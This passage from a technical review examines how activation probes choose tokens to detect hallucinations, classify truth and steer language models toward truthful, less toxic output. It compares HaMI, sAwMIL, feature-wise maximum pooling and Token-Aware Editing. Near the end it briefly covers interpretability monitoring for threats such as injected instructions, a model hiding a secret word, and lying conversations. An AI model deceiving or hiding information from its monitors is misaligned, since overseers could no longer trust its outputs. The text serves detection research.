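| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.751 | 0.770 | 0.814 | 0.834 |

Without the weighting, HaMI was only slightly better on the two smaller models than SAPLMA, which read the last token. On the largest model, it beat SAPLMA by 0.044, with most of the gain on SQuAD and BioASQ. The weighting added another 0.02 to 0.03. Agreement between samples is a good detector even without a probe. Fujikawa and Sato used it that way and got AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.88.

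The ablation is a better test of token selection than the comparison with SAPLMA, because it keeps HaMI's approach but uses a fixed token position. SAPLMA differs from HaMI in other ways, such as its larger network.

| Model and question set | First token | Second-last token | Last token | Selected by HaMI | Selected by HaMI, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B, TriviaQA | 0.849 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.897 | 0.854 |
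| LLaMA-8B, SQuAD | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.783 |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.849 | 0.873 | 0.903 | 0.883 |
| Mistral-12B, SQuAD | 0.799 | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.837 | 0.813 |

The results for fixed positions presumably include the weighting too, since the last token beats unweighted HaMI in three of the four rows. If so, selecting tokens instead of reading the last one adds 0.018 on average, and the weighting adds 0.033. With only about 400 test answers, the smallest of these differences, such as 0.890 against 0.897, could be due to chance.

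These four cases offer little support for Niu and colleagues' argument that selection becomes more useful as answers get longer. In row order, the average answer had 10, 17.5, 13.5 and 15 tokens, and the gains over the last token were 0.007, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.012. The gain was smallest for the shortest answers, but it was largest at 13.5 tokens rather than 17.5. The range of lengths is also too narrow to show how any of these positions would perform in a paragraph.

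HaMI worked about equally well when Niu and colleagues replaced the 0.1 in the formula for k with values between 0 and 0.2. A value of 0 selects only the highest-scoring token, so on short answers HaMI is nearly the same as a probe that uses the maximum token score in both training and detection.

Weighted HaMI also transferred well to question sets it had not trained on, where its average AUROC was 7% to 9% higher than SAPLMA's. The weighting may explain much of this advantage, because it is based on agreement between samples, which needs no training and works on any set of questions.

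### Finding where a claim becomes true or false

HaMI treats an answer as correct if it has no suspicious tokens. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad look for signals of both truth and falsehood, and expect to find each where the claim is completed.

The model may not carry the signal to the end of the text, and the position of the claim varies, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that a probe needs a flexible way to find the right token.

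Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also criticise two other assumptions behind most truth probes. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, so anything a probe doesn't classify as true must be false. The second is that labels based on the facts match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for judging it. They therefore add a third class, "neither", for statements the model has too little information to support or reject.

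Their probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), uses support vector machines, which look for a linear boundary with a wide gap between two classes. Its training has three stages:

1. A support vector machine learns from whole statements under the multiple-instance rule. For the "true" class, this means that a true statement should have at least one token on the positive side of the boundary, while all tokens of other statements should fall on the negative side.
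2. The trained machine scores every token in the positive statements. A token gets a positive label if its score is among the highest across all these statements and it belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens get negative labels.
3. An ordinary support vector machine learns from these token labels, ignoring which statement each token came from.

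A setting η determines what share of tokens counts as high-scoring in the second stage. This stage can take several tokens from one statement and none from another, whereas HaMI always takes at least one from each response.

So sAwMIL needs some help locating the claim. During training, it receives a boundary within each statement, such as the one between "The city of Riga is in" and "Latvia". This boundary is easy to mark in statements built from templates, but an annotator or a helper model would have to mark it in free-form answers.

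Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one such probe for each class and combine their outputs into three probabilities. They then use conformal prediction, which compares a new statement with calibration statements and returns a set of labels. The set contains the correct label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, if new statements resemble the calibration data. A set containing only "true" is a confident classification, a set with several labels indicates uncertainty, and an empty set means the statement is too unusual to classify.

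### Results for true, false and neither

The test data contains about 22,700 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines, and the meanings of words. The statements in the "neither" class use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated the names from letter sequences common in real ones, then removed any that turned out to exist. They tested 16 models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters and measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing.

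Probes trained only to separate true from false at the last token did moderately well. A statement counted as "neither" when conformal prediction did not return exactly one label, but the probes often classified statements about invented places as true or false with high confidence. When asked directly, many models overused one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for instance, chose "false" too often.

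The most useful comparison for token position is a support vector machine trained at the last token on all three classes, which performed about as well as sAwMIL on new statements from the same dataset. Much of sAwMIL's lead over the true-or-false probes therefore seems to come from training on the third class. Selecting tokens had a clearer benefit across subjects, as sAwMIL did best when probes trained on one subject, such as cities, were tested on another, such as medicines.

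The probe trained on the last token got worse when it had to classify statements from all their tokens, while sAwMIL did not. But this test gave each statement the class with the highest score at any token, and the last-token probe was never trained on words like "the" or "of". The drop is another case of training and reading a probe at different positions, so it doesn't show that the last token lacks the information. The statements are also short, and the claim usually ends right before the full stop, so testing the argument about carrying the signal forward would require more text after the claim.

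Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also checked whether the probes' directions affect what the models write. They shifted the activation at the end of "The city of Riga is in" along a probe's direction and measured how much the log-probability of "Latvia" changed compared with that of a random continuation of the same length. At the strongest setting, the extra effect on the correct continuation was 0.439 standard deviations for sAwMIL's "true" direction and 0.155 for the difference between class averages. A last-token probe from *Truth is Universal* reached 0.411, so a probe can find a direction that influences the output without selecting tokens.

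In sAwMIL, the directions for "true" and "false" were far from exact opposites, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take as evidence that models do not represent truth on a single line. The probes' design may explain part of this. Each direction has to separate its class from both the opposite class and the statements about invented names. If both directions point away from the invented names, they will be less opposed to each other.

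The invented names also make the third class harder to interpret. A probe could recognise "Staakess" as an unfamiliar string of letters without detecting that the model lacks the relevant fact. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements are stand-ins that need further validation. They suggest testing on events from after a model's training data ends, which would involve familiar names and unknown facts.

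### A separate maximum for each feature

HaMI gives each token a score and then selects tokens. Fujikawa and Sato select at an earlier stage. Their detector adapts a 2014 method for classifying sentences and computes 256 learned features for every token. For each feature, it keeps the highest value anywhere in the response:

u_ij = max(0, W_j·h_i)

v_j = max_i u_ij

z = Σ_j w_j v_j

Here h_i is the activation at token i, W_j is the weight vector for feature j, and w_j is how much that feature counts towards the final score z. A sigmoid turns z into a probability that the response contains a hallucination.

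When a detector takes the maximum of each feature across tokens before scoring, different features can come from different tokens. Suppose one token has feature values (2, 0), another has (0, 1.5), and both features have a weight of 1. Scoring the tokens separately gives 2 and 1.5, so the maximum token score is 2. Taking the maximum of each feature first gives (2, 1.5), which scores 3.5. Two weak signs of an error in different parts of a response can therefore add up.

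Using more features raised the AUROC for LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA from 0.833 with one feature to 0.917 with 16 and 0.924 with 256. With one feature, the method is close to taking a linear probe's highest score, so most of the improvement came from tracking several features at once.

### The gradient argument

Fujikawa and Sato give a theoretical reason for choosing the maximum over the mean. Training changes the weights according to the gradient, which measures how much the score z would respond to a small change in each weight. Suppose a response has T tokens and a feature has the value u on s of them and zero on the rest. The maximum passes on u, while the mean passes on only (s/T)u, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor. The squared size of the gradient is then larger for the maximum by a factor of about

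(T/s)²

With two informative tokens out of 40, the factor is 400.

The squared size matters because it determines how much a response's own margin improves after one small training step on that response. If m is the current margin and η is the step size, the improvement is approximately

η‖∇z‖² / (1 + e^m)

where ∇z is the gradient of z. At equal margins, a larger gradient therefore means faster improvement on that response.

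The result depends on the strong assumptions that uninformative tokens have a value of exactly zero for the feature and that informative ones have values within fixed limits. The proof covers only hallucinated responses, compares the two methods at the same weights, and considers each response after a training step on that response alone. As Fujikawa and Sato point out, it doesn't establish that the maximum trains faster when all responses share one set of weights. They also trained both versions with the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients and so probably removes some of the advantage.

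### Results on short answers

Fujikawa and Sato used the same four question sets as Niu and colleagues and reran HaMI on their own data. They asked the models to answer in one complete sentence, and the average answer length ranged from about 6 to 35 tokens. The table shows the average AUROC over the four sets.

| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | LLaMA-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 |
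| SAPLMA | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| HaMI, unweighted | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| HaMI, weighted | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Mean of each feature | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 |

The maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and question set, by 0.007 to 0.027. It also scored higher on average than weighted HaMI on the two larger models, without requiring extra sampled answers. Once the activations were available, it scored thousands of answers per second, while weighted HaMI took several seconds per answer.

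The gap between the maximum and the mean was smallest, at 0.007, on BioASQ with LLaMA-3.3-70B, where answers were longest. If dilution explained the gap, it should be widest for long answers. The gap was still 0.012 on TriviaQA with Mistral, where half the answers had four tokens or fewer, too few for much dilution. The maximum may therefore help for reasons that have little to do with finding a few informative tokens among many.

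The simple mean, which selects no tokens, also beat unweighted HaMI in 11 of the 12 combinations. Different training settings may contribute, since Fujikawa and Sato used HaMI's published design but tuned the number of features for their own pooling methods. Still, if averaging all tokens works as well, it is hard to attribute HaMI's results on short answers to token selection.

On the largest model, the last-token probe almost matched the maximum on TriviaQA (0.934 against 0.937), slightly exceeded it on BioASQ (0.888 against 0.884), and equalled or beat unweighted HaMI on all four question sets. This contradicts Niu and colleagues' results for the same model, in which unweighted HaMI was well ahead of SAPLMA. Fujikawa and Sato used about twice as much training data on three of the four sets, a different judge model, and a more compressed version of LLaMA-3.3-70B. Any of these differences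 could have changed the ranking.

LLaMA-3.3-70B also wrote the longest answers, so length alone doesn't make the last token a poor choice. Whether the answer ends cleanly may matter more. The end of a complete sentence with one claim is a natural place for the model to summarise that claim, unlike the end of an answer that runs on into other subjects.

Small differences between these methods deserve caution. For BioASQ with LLaMA-3.3-70B, the maximum with 256 features has an AUROC of 0.884 in the main results but 0.916 in a separate experiment on the number of features. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods.

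The last-token probe is Fujikawa and Sato's version of Orgad and colleagues' method, but it doesn't read the exact answer tokens, the step that made that method work best. In Orgad and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving from the last token to the exact answer raised the average AUROC by 0.10. Here, the maximum beats the last token by between 0.01 and 0.05. The models and questions differ, so these figures don't show which method is better, but reading the exact answer could do as well as learned selection.

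### Why the order of operations matters

In another experiment, Fujikawa and Sato kept the same small network but changed when it pools. One version takes the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations and then computes features from the result. The other computes features for each token and then takes the maximum.

Computing the features before pooling raised the maximum's AUROC by 0.007 to 0.057, while the mean's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. The largest gain was on TriviaQA with LLaMA-3.3-70B, from 0.880 to 0.937. On raw activations, the maximum was worse than the mean in nine of the twelve combinations, but with features computed first, it was better in all twelve.

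The earlier example with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) shows how this can happen. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate gives (3, 3), so the difference between the coordinates, which was informative in each token, is now zero. If the network first computes that difference as a feature, the tokens have values of 3 and −3, and the network then sets the negative value to 0. The maximum is 3, so the information is kept.

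The mean loses little in either order, because the two orders would give the same result without the cut-off at zero. Studies that report poor results for "max pooling" may have tested the version that mixes raw coordinates, in which case their results are weak evidence about a maximum over learned features or token scores.

### Results on long responses

A response of several hundred tokens is a harder test for any fixed position. Fujikawa and Sato used LongFact, limited responses to 256 or 1,024 tokens, and asked the models to make a set number of points in four to five sentences each. At the higher limit, test and validation responses averaged 391 tokens for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 922 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 983 for LLaMA-3.3-70B. They trained separate detectors for each limit. The table gives the AUROC at the 1,024-token limit.

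| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | LLaMA-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.748 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| SAPLMA | 0.742 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
| HaMI, unweighted | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| HaMI, weighted | 0.815 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Mean of each feature | 0.851 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

All the methods that used the whole response beat both fixed-position probes. The maximum beat them by 0.068 to 0.218, a much larger margin than on most of the short answers. This is the strongest evidence in these studies for using more than the last token. A long response contains many claims, and its final full stop directly follows only the last one.

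From the shorter length limit to the longer one, the maximum's lead over the last-token probe rose from 0.131 to 0.180 for Mistral, but fell from 0.133 to 0.113 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 0.126 to 0.068 for LLaMA-3.3-70B. The prompts and the share of hallucinated responses also changed between the limits, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

HaMI's weighting added nothing on LongFact, probably because two long responses rarely have exactly the same meaning, whether they are right or wrong. HaMI's choice of k may also hurt it here, because averaging the 99 highest scores in a 983-token response gives one invented date little influence. Niu and colleagues tested other values of k only on short answers.

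The detector's training data for the two larger models contained very few hallucinations. At the 1,024-token limit, Mistral had 69 hallucinated responses among 986 and LLaMA-3.3-70B had 35 among 981. LLaMA-3.1-8B had the opposite imbalance, with only 84 correct responses among 956. With 35 positive examples and 256 features, a detector can easily overfit. The test set for LLaMA-3.3-70B also contains only 75 hallucinated responses, some of which are different answers to the same prompt.

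The labels are even more uncertain. LongFact has no reference answers, so GPT-5 mini labeled each response from memory. It labeled about 95% of LLaMA-3.3-70B's longest test responses correct, although each makes dozens of claims. A model working from memory probably misses many small errors, and the procedure rechecks only the responses first labeled wrong. The labels were also very sensitive to the prompt. At the 256-token limit, adding a requested length and structure to the prompt cut the share of Mistral's responses labeled hallucinated from 84% to 12%.

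Fujikawa and Sato compared the judge with human labels on TruthfulQA, where it agreed in 95.3% of 1,853 cases. It rejected 869 of 873 wrong answers and 83 of 980 correct ones. But those answers were short and came with references, so this comparison is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on LongFact. A detector could score well on LongFact partly by predicting which responses GPT-5 mini tends to reject.

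The tests also don't show how the detector would handle responses much longer than its training examples. Its formula is close to that of MultiMax, whose 20-head version flagged most of the very long harmless inputs in the Gemini tests. AUROC can't reveal this problem when all the test responses have similar lengths. Anyone using the feature-wise maximum on documents of varying length should measure false alarms separately for each length.

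## Weighting tokens by mutual information

HaMI, sAwMIL and attention probes use labels to learn which tokens matter. Mutual information can weight tokens without labels, by measuring how much their activations have in common. *Token-Aware Editing of Internal Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) uses this weighting to steer models towards truthful and harmless text. Most of its results therefore concern the steered model's output, but it also compares several ways of choosing tokens.

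### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy H(X) of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is. It uses the formula for semantic entropy with base-2 logarithms, −Σ p log₂ p, so the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The joint entropy H(X,Y) applies the same formula to pairs of values. The mutual information of X and Y is

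I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Two independent fair coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so they share 0 bits of information. If the second coin always matches the first, the joint entropy is 1 bit, so they share 1 bit.

The most relevant quantity for a detector is the mutual information between an activation and the label. In a balanced set of matched pairs, such as the "Paris" and "Berlin" sentences, the label has 1 bit of entropy. The activation at "is" has no mutual information with the label, while the activation at the city's name can have up to 1 bit. Token-Aware Editing instead measures the mutual information between two tokens' activations.

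### A histogram estimate

To compare two activations, the method treats the numbers in each vector as repeated measurements. It sorts them into bins and uses the share of numbers in each bin as a probability. Suppose each activation has eight numbers, and the two bins are high (H) and low (L):

- first token: HHHHLLLL
- second token: HHHLLLLH

Each vector is half H and half L, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. Reading the two vectors side by side gives three HH pairs, three LL pairs, one HL and one LH. The joint entropy is

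2 × (3/8) log₂(8/3) + 2 × (1/8) log₂ 8 ≈ 1.81 bits

so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.81 = 0.19 bits.

An estimate this small can easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to place four Hs in the second vector, and 34 of them give at least 0.19 bits. The average over all 70 is 0.11 bits, although vectors arranged at random have nothing to do with each other. The estimate can't be negative, so accidental matches only push it up. For unrelated vectors of N numbers sorted into M bins each, the upward bias is roughly

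(M − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits

An attention head in LLaMA-3-8B outputs 128 numbers per token. Sorting them into ten bins to estimate mutual information would make two unrelated outputs appear to share nearly half a bit. This error adds a similar amount to the estimate for every pair of tokens, which makes the differences between pairs relatively smaller.

Mutual information also doesn't distinguish positive from negative relationships. HHHHLLLL and LLLLHHHH have one bit of mutual information because each determines the other, but averaging two such vectors would cancel out much of their content.

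### From a graph to a weighted average

Token-Aware Editing builds on Inference-Time Intervention, Li and colleagues' method of shifting selected attention heads in a truthful direction while the model writes. Li and colleagues find that direction from last-token activations. Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the first-sentence rule) argue that the last token loses information about the earlier ones even though it can attend to them. For each head, they combine all the tokens of an answer in four steps:

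1. Each token becomes a node in a graph and holds its activation h_i. The question's tokens are left out.
2. The edge between tokens i and j gets the weight e_ij, the estimated mutual information of their activations.
3. Each token's activation is replaced by a weighted average of all the activations, v_i = Σ_j e_ij h_j / Σ_j e_ij.
4. The plain mean of the new activations gives one vector for the answer, and a linear probe trains on these vectors.

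Repeating the third step with updated edges made little difference, so one round is the default.

Combining the last two steps shows how much each original token counts. For an answer of m tokens, the final vector is Σ_j c_j h_j, with

c_j = (1/m) Σ_i (e_ij / D_i), where D_i = Σ_k e_ik

The weights c_j add up to 1. (The published formula divides by m − 1 instead of m, which changes the length of the vector but not the tokens' relative weights.)

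Each token also has an edge to itself, with weight e_ii = H(h_i), which is the most information any other token can share with it. So c_j lies between 1/m² and (m + 1)/(2m), and the upper bound is about half for a long answer. This means the method reweights tokens but can't drop one completely, as HaMI can, or put nearly all the weight on one, as an attention probe can.

The weights can also stay much closer to equal than these limits suggest. Suppose an answer has five tokens with an entropy of 2 bits each. Each pair among the first four shares 1 bit, but each of the four shares only 0.1 bits with the fifth. The fifth token then gets a weight of 0.18, and the others get about 0.20 each, as in a plain mean. If the fifth token shared nothing with the others, its weight would be exactly 0.20, because it would keep its own activation and contribute nothing to theirs. The graph therefore does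 not filter out unrelated tokens. If a weakly related token is the wrong name in an otherwise harmless answer, the graph slightly weakens the evidence of the error.

These formulas don't use labels, so given the same activations, a token gets the same weight whether the probe is meant to detect falsehood, toxicity or anything else. Labels are used only when the probe trains on the combined vectors. If "Sydney" gets a high weight in the answer about Australia's capital, it is because its activation shares information with those of other tokens, and that information may have nothing to do with the error.

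### The comparison on TruthfulQA

Wang and colleagues tested different choices of tokens on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. They trained on half the questions and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. They used the probes only to choose which 16 heads to steer, based on the probes' accuracy. The steering direction in each head was the difference between the average activations of truthful and untruthful answers.

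The main score, True*Info, is the percentage of answers that fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B models judged truthful multiplied by the percentage they judged informative. It penalises evasive answers such as "I have no comment", which are truthful but uninformative. At twice the usual steering strength, for instance, 98.8% of the answers were truthful but only 38.5% were informative, giving a True*Info of 38.0.

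In the table, Info is True*Info divided by True. MC1 is the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model gives the highest probability to the best answer.

| Tokens used to find the direction | True*Info | True | Info | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0 | 69.5 | 89 | 39.1 |
| End-of-sentence token | 69.0 | 79.8 | 86 | 41.1 |
| Random token | 72.6 | 82.1 | 88 | 43.3 |
| Plain average | 76.7 | 81.1 | 95 | 43.5 |
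| Similarity graph | 80.9 | 86.1 | 94 | 48.7 |
| Mutual-information graph | 83.2 | 88.9 | 94 | 48.9 |

On True\*Info, the mutual-information graph scored 14.2 points higher than the end-of-sentence token, a graph weighted by the similarity of activations scored 11.9 points higher, and the plain average scored 7.7 points higher. Using mutual information instead of similarity therefore added 2.3 points on True\*Info and only 0.2 points on MC1.

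Compared with the last token, the plain average mostly improved informativeness. It raised Info from 86% to 95%, but True only from 79.8% to 81.1%, which is lower than for a random token. The similarity graph raised True by another 5 points, so weighting tokens by how they relate to one another may help with truthfulness. It is less clear that mutual information is the right measure.

The 2.8-point difference in True between the two graphs could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues report that their results come from multiple rounds, but their tables have no error bars. With 817 questions, the difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points if the errors are independent. The actual standard error may be smaller because both methods answered the same questions, but this estimate leaves out variation between training runs.

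The result also depends heavily on steering strength. Among the values tested, the complete system scored highest at the default of 15, and raising the strength to 25 reduced True*Info from about 88 to 61. Comparing every row at the same strength can favour directions that happen to work well at that strength.

### Steering and detection

Better steering doesn't necessarily mean better detection. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, two probes that classified statements about equally well had very different effects when added to the model's activations.

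The best tokens for steering may differ from the best tokens for detection. Steering changes the activations from which the model writes each next word, mostly in the middle of a sentence. A direction learned from mid-sentence tokens may therefore work better for steering than one learned from the end, even if the end is better for classifying the answer. This could explain why a random token did better than the last one.

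The complete system's advantage over Inference-Time Intervention also shrank when Wang and colleagues steered along the probe's weight vector instead of the difference between class averages, which doesn't use the probe's weights. With the weight vector, the system scored 75.1 and Inference-Time Intervention scored 68.3. With class averages, the scores were 87.8 and 69.0.

In one experiment, probes trained on last tokens were on average more than 10 percentage points less accurate when tested on every token instead of only the last one. In another, which also tested on every token, probes trained on the graph's output were on average 2.7 points more accurate than probes trained on last tokens and 1.5 points more accurate than those trained on random tokens.

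These figures suggest that the graph-trained probe still performed much worse on individual tokens than the last-token probe did on last tokens. Testing on every token also means giving each token its answer's label, which limits how accurate any probe can be. Neither experiment included a probe trained on the plain average or tested how well the graph's combined vector classifies whole answers, which a detector would need to do.

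### Adjusting the strength at each token

The complete system also varies the steering strength from token to token. This alone raised True*Info from 62.0 to 80.3, and combining it with the mutual-information graph raised the score to 87.8.

The strength depends on a second classifier, trained on individual tokens. For each untruthful answer, Wang and colleagues find the correct answer to the same question that differs from it in the fewest tokens. They label the tokens just before a difference 1 and the rest 0. For example, if the answers about the UK are "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is London", then "is" gets the label 1 because the model is about to write the wrong city.

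At each step, the steering strength is

15 × (0.8m + 0.2u)

where m is this classifier's score and u is the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With m = 0.9 and u = 0.5, the strength is 12.3. With both at 0.1, it is 1.5.

The Paris and London answers get the same m at "is", so m can only indicate that answers tend to go wrong there. That may be enough for steering, since pushing the model towards the truth does little harm if it was already about to write "London". But a detector that used m would flag both answers.

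On eight other models, the complete system beat Inference-Time Intervention seven times, by 5 to 23 points. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat it scored 1.3 points lower.

### Toxicity and other tests

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to toxic text, using RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead models to write offensive continuations. They trained on 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic examples, then generated 25 continuations for each of 100 test prompts and scored them with the Perspective API, an automatic classifier.

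| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.44 | 0.41 | 3.7 |
| DeStein | 0.26 | 0.13 | 16.3 |
| Token-Aware Editing | 0.18 | 0.05 | 23.8 |

Token-Aware Editing reduced toxicity more than DeStein, an earlier steering method that treats each text as a whole, but it produced less fluent text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model, and lower values indicate more fluent writing.

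Wang and colleagues attribute the toxicity results to the many harmful tokens in the training texts, which should make a signal combined from all tokens more distinctive. This is plausible, since a slur or an insult can affect an average directly. But they tested only the complete system on toxicity, without comparing the graph with a plain average or the last token. The token labels are also rougher than for TruthfulQA, because the method pairs each toxic text with the non-toxic text that differs from it in the fewest tokens, even if the two are about different subjects. Many of the differing tokens may therefore have nothing to do with toxicity.

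The same design lowered a model's share of stereotypical answers from 64.8% to 50.3%, where 50% is ideal. On a set of malicious instructions, it reduced the share of successful attacks on LLaMA-7B from 46.1% to 15.0%.

There appears to be no replication of the token comparison, but another team has tested the complete system. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models correct false claims embedded in ordinary tasks, such as a request to summarise Einstein's Nobel speech on relativity (his prize was for other work). It used 134 prompts where Qwen3.5-9B corrected the claim when it appeared alone but went along with it inside the task. Token-Aware Editing raised Qwen's correction rate from 0% to 23.1%, compared with 12.7% for Inference-Time Intervention. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, it raised the rate from 39.6% to 55.9%, whereas Inference-Time Intervention lowered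 it to 20.1%. However, LLaMA's text also became more repetitive, with a measure of repetition rising from 0.037 to 0.228. These results support the complete system over steering based on the last token, but they don't isolate the contribution of mutual information.

Chen and colleagues also propose a different way to find important tokens without labels. They look for a run of tokens that gets much more attention from the last token in late layers than in early ones. These runs overlapped closely with the false claims. Steering Qwen by adding the run's average activation to the last token raised its correction rate to 35%, compared with 10% for random tokens.

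### Information about the correct answer

Mutual information can also relate a token to the correct answer instead of to other tokens. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, measured this in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They ran each model on the correct solution to a mathematics problem and recorded its activation. They then estimated the mutual information between that activation and the activation at each step of the model's own reasoning.

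Most steps had low, stable values, with occasional sharp peaks. Qian and colleagues count a value as a peak if it is above

Q3 + 1.5 (Q3 − Q1)

where Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the values in that chain. Peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of the steps, depending on the model. The words that the model was most likely to write from these activations included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore", which Qian and colleagues call thinking tokens. In terms of position, each peak is where the model is about to write "Wait", one token before the word itself.

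Stopping models from writing thinking tokens lowered their accuracy on mathematics problems, while blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. This comparison is weaker evidence if the other tokens were less common. "So" and "Let" appear constantly in written reasoning, but most words in a model's vocabulary would rarely come up in a mathematics problem, so blocking them would change little.

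These peaks don't show where a truth probe should read. Finding them requires the correct answer, which a detector doesn't have. An activation can also contain information about the correct answer without indicating whether the model will give that answer. For example, the correct answer may be easy to extract just before "Wait", even if the model later settles on a different one.

Qian and colleagues support their interpretation with a bound on the probability of error:

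error ≤ ½ [H(y) − Σ_j I(y; h_j | h_1, ..., h_(j−1))]

Here y is the correct answer, and each term in the sum is the information about y that token j adds beyond what the earlier tokens carry. The proof applies to the best possible predictor using all the activations, which need not be the model itself. The peaks, however, come from measuring each token separately. A peak at "Wait" could add nothing to the sum if earlier tokens carried the same information.

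### Thousands of dimensions

Qian and colleagues don't estimate mutual information itself, because accurate estimates are difficult for vectors with many dimensions. They use the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which checks whether samples that are close together in one variable are also close together in the other. For n samples, it is

tr(K_X C K_Y C) / (n − 1)²

K_X and K_Y are tables of the similarity between every pair of samples, C subtracts the averages from the tables, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. The measure detects many kinds of dependence, but its values aren't in bits. They also depend on how quickly similarity falls with distance, which Qian and colleagues chose by search.

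A histogram fails in this setting because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With only two bins per coordinate, ten coordinates give 1,024 cells, and 4,096 coordinates give about 10^1233. In a dataset of a few thousand texts, nearly every text would be alone in its cell. Each occupied cell would then contain a single label, so the activation would appear to determine the label completely. With balanced labels, the estimated mutual information would be 1 bit, even if the labels were assigned by coin flips.

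Token-Aware Editing avoids this by treating a head's 128 numbers as 128 measurements of one variable. This makes the calculation possible, but the result describes how the coordinates of two particular vectors line up, not how much information one token carries about another across many texts.

Even a perfect estimate of the mutual information between activations and labels might not identify the best position. If no two texts in a dataset produce exactly the same activation at some position, the activation there identifies the text and so contains all the information about the label. This could be true of both the last token and the exact answer, but they differ in how easily a small probe can extract that information.

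A probe's loss provides a more useful measure. If L is its average logistic loss on new texts, in bits, then

I(h; label) ≥ H(label) − L

up to sampling error. With balanced labels and a loss of 0.4 bits, the activation must carry at least 0.6 bits about the label. Ranking positions by this bound means training a probe at each one and comparing the losses, which is close to what Orgad and colleagues did with AUROC.

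### Choosing which activations to explain

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also tests signals that need no labels, on a large scale and in a related task. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Each description takes about 130 tokens to write, so describing every position in a conversation is slow. The paper tests which positions are worth describing when someone is looking for a threat, such as a hidden instruction or a lie.

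They generated 4.7 million explanations across four models and four datasets, and another model judged whether each one was about the threat. They then tested whether 13 signals could predict the useful positions. Several signals came from information theory, such as the entropy of the next-word probabilities and surprisal, though none was mutual information. Surprisal is −log p, which is high when a token was improbable.

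The signals worked only moderately well, with a median AUROC of 0.58 when each was scored in whichever direction worked better. Signals from the activations, such as how far the vector moved from the previous token's, were the strongest in 11 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, and the entropy and surprisal signals never were. High entropy marked useful positions when a model was hiding a secret word, but low entropy marked them for one set of injected instructions, perhaps because fluent instructions are easy to predict.

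A simple classifier that used only each token's place in the conversation, such as whether it was in the user's message or the model's reply, beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. Training on labels that showed which positions were useful gave it an advantage, as did the predictable location of the threat in each dataset. On three datasets, describing only its top-ranked 5% of positions kept at least 95.8% of the success rate of describing every position. On Liars' Bench, which contains honest and lying conversations, this kept 81.3%, because the evidence was spread over the whole conversation.

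A signal could also have a good AUROC even when its top-ranked position was useless. In seven of the ten combinations where useful positions were rare, the position that the best single signal ranked highest never produced a useful explanation. This position was often a token at the start of the conversation, where activations are unusual regardless of the content. One such position barely affects an AUROC calculated over thousands of tokens, but a detector that reads only the top-ranked token depends entirely on it.

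Torrielli and colleagues measured whether explanations were relevant, not whether a probe could classify the activations, so their ranking may not apply to truth or toxicity probes.

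## Detecting toxicity rather than falsehood

Individual words may reveal toxicity more often than falsehood. The word "idiot" is insulting in most sentences that contain it, whereas "Berlin" makes a false statement after "The capital of France is" and a true one after "The capital of Germany is". This pattern seems to hold for open insults, but it doesn't for quotations, veiled threats or prejudice expressed in polite words.

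### Which words drive the score

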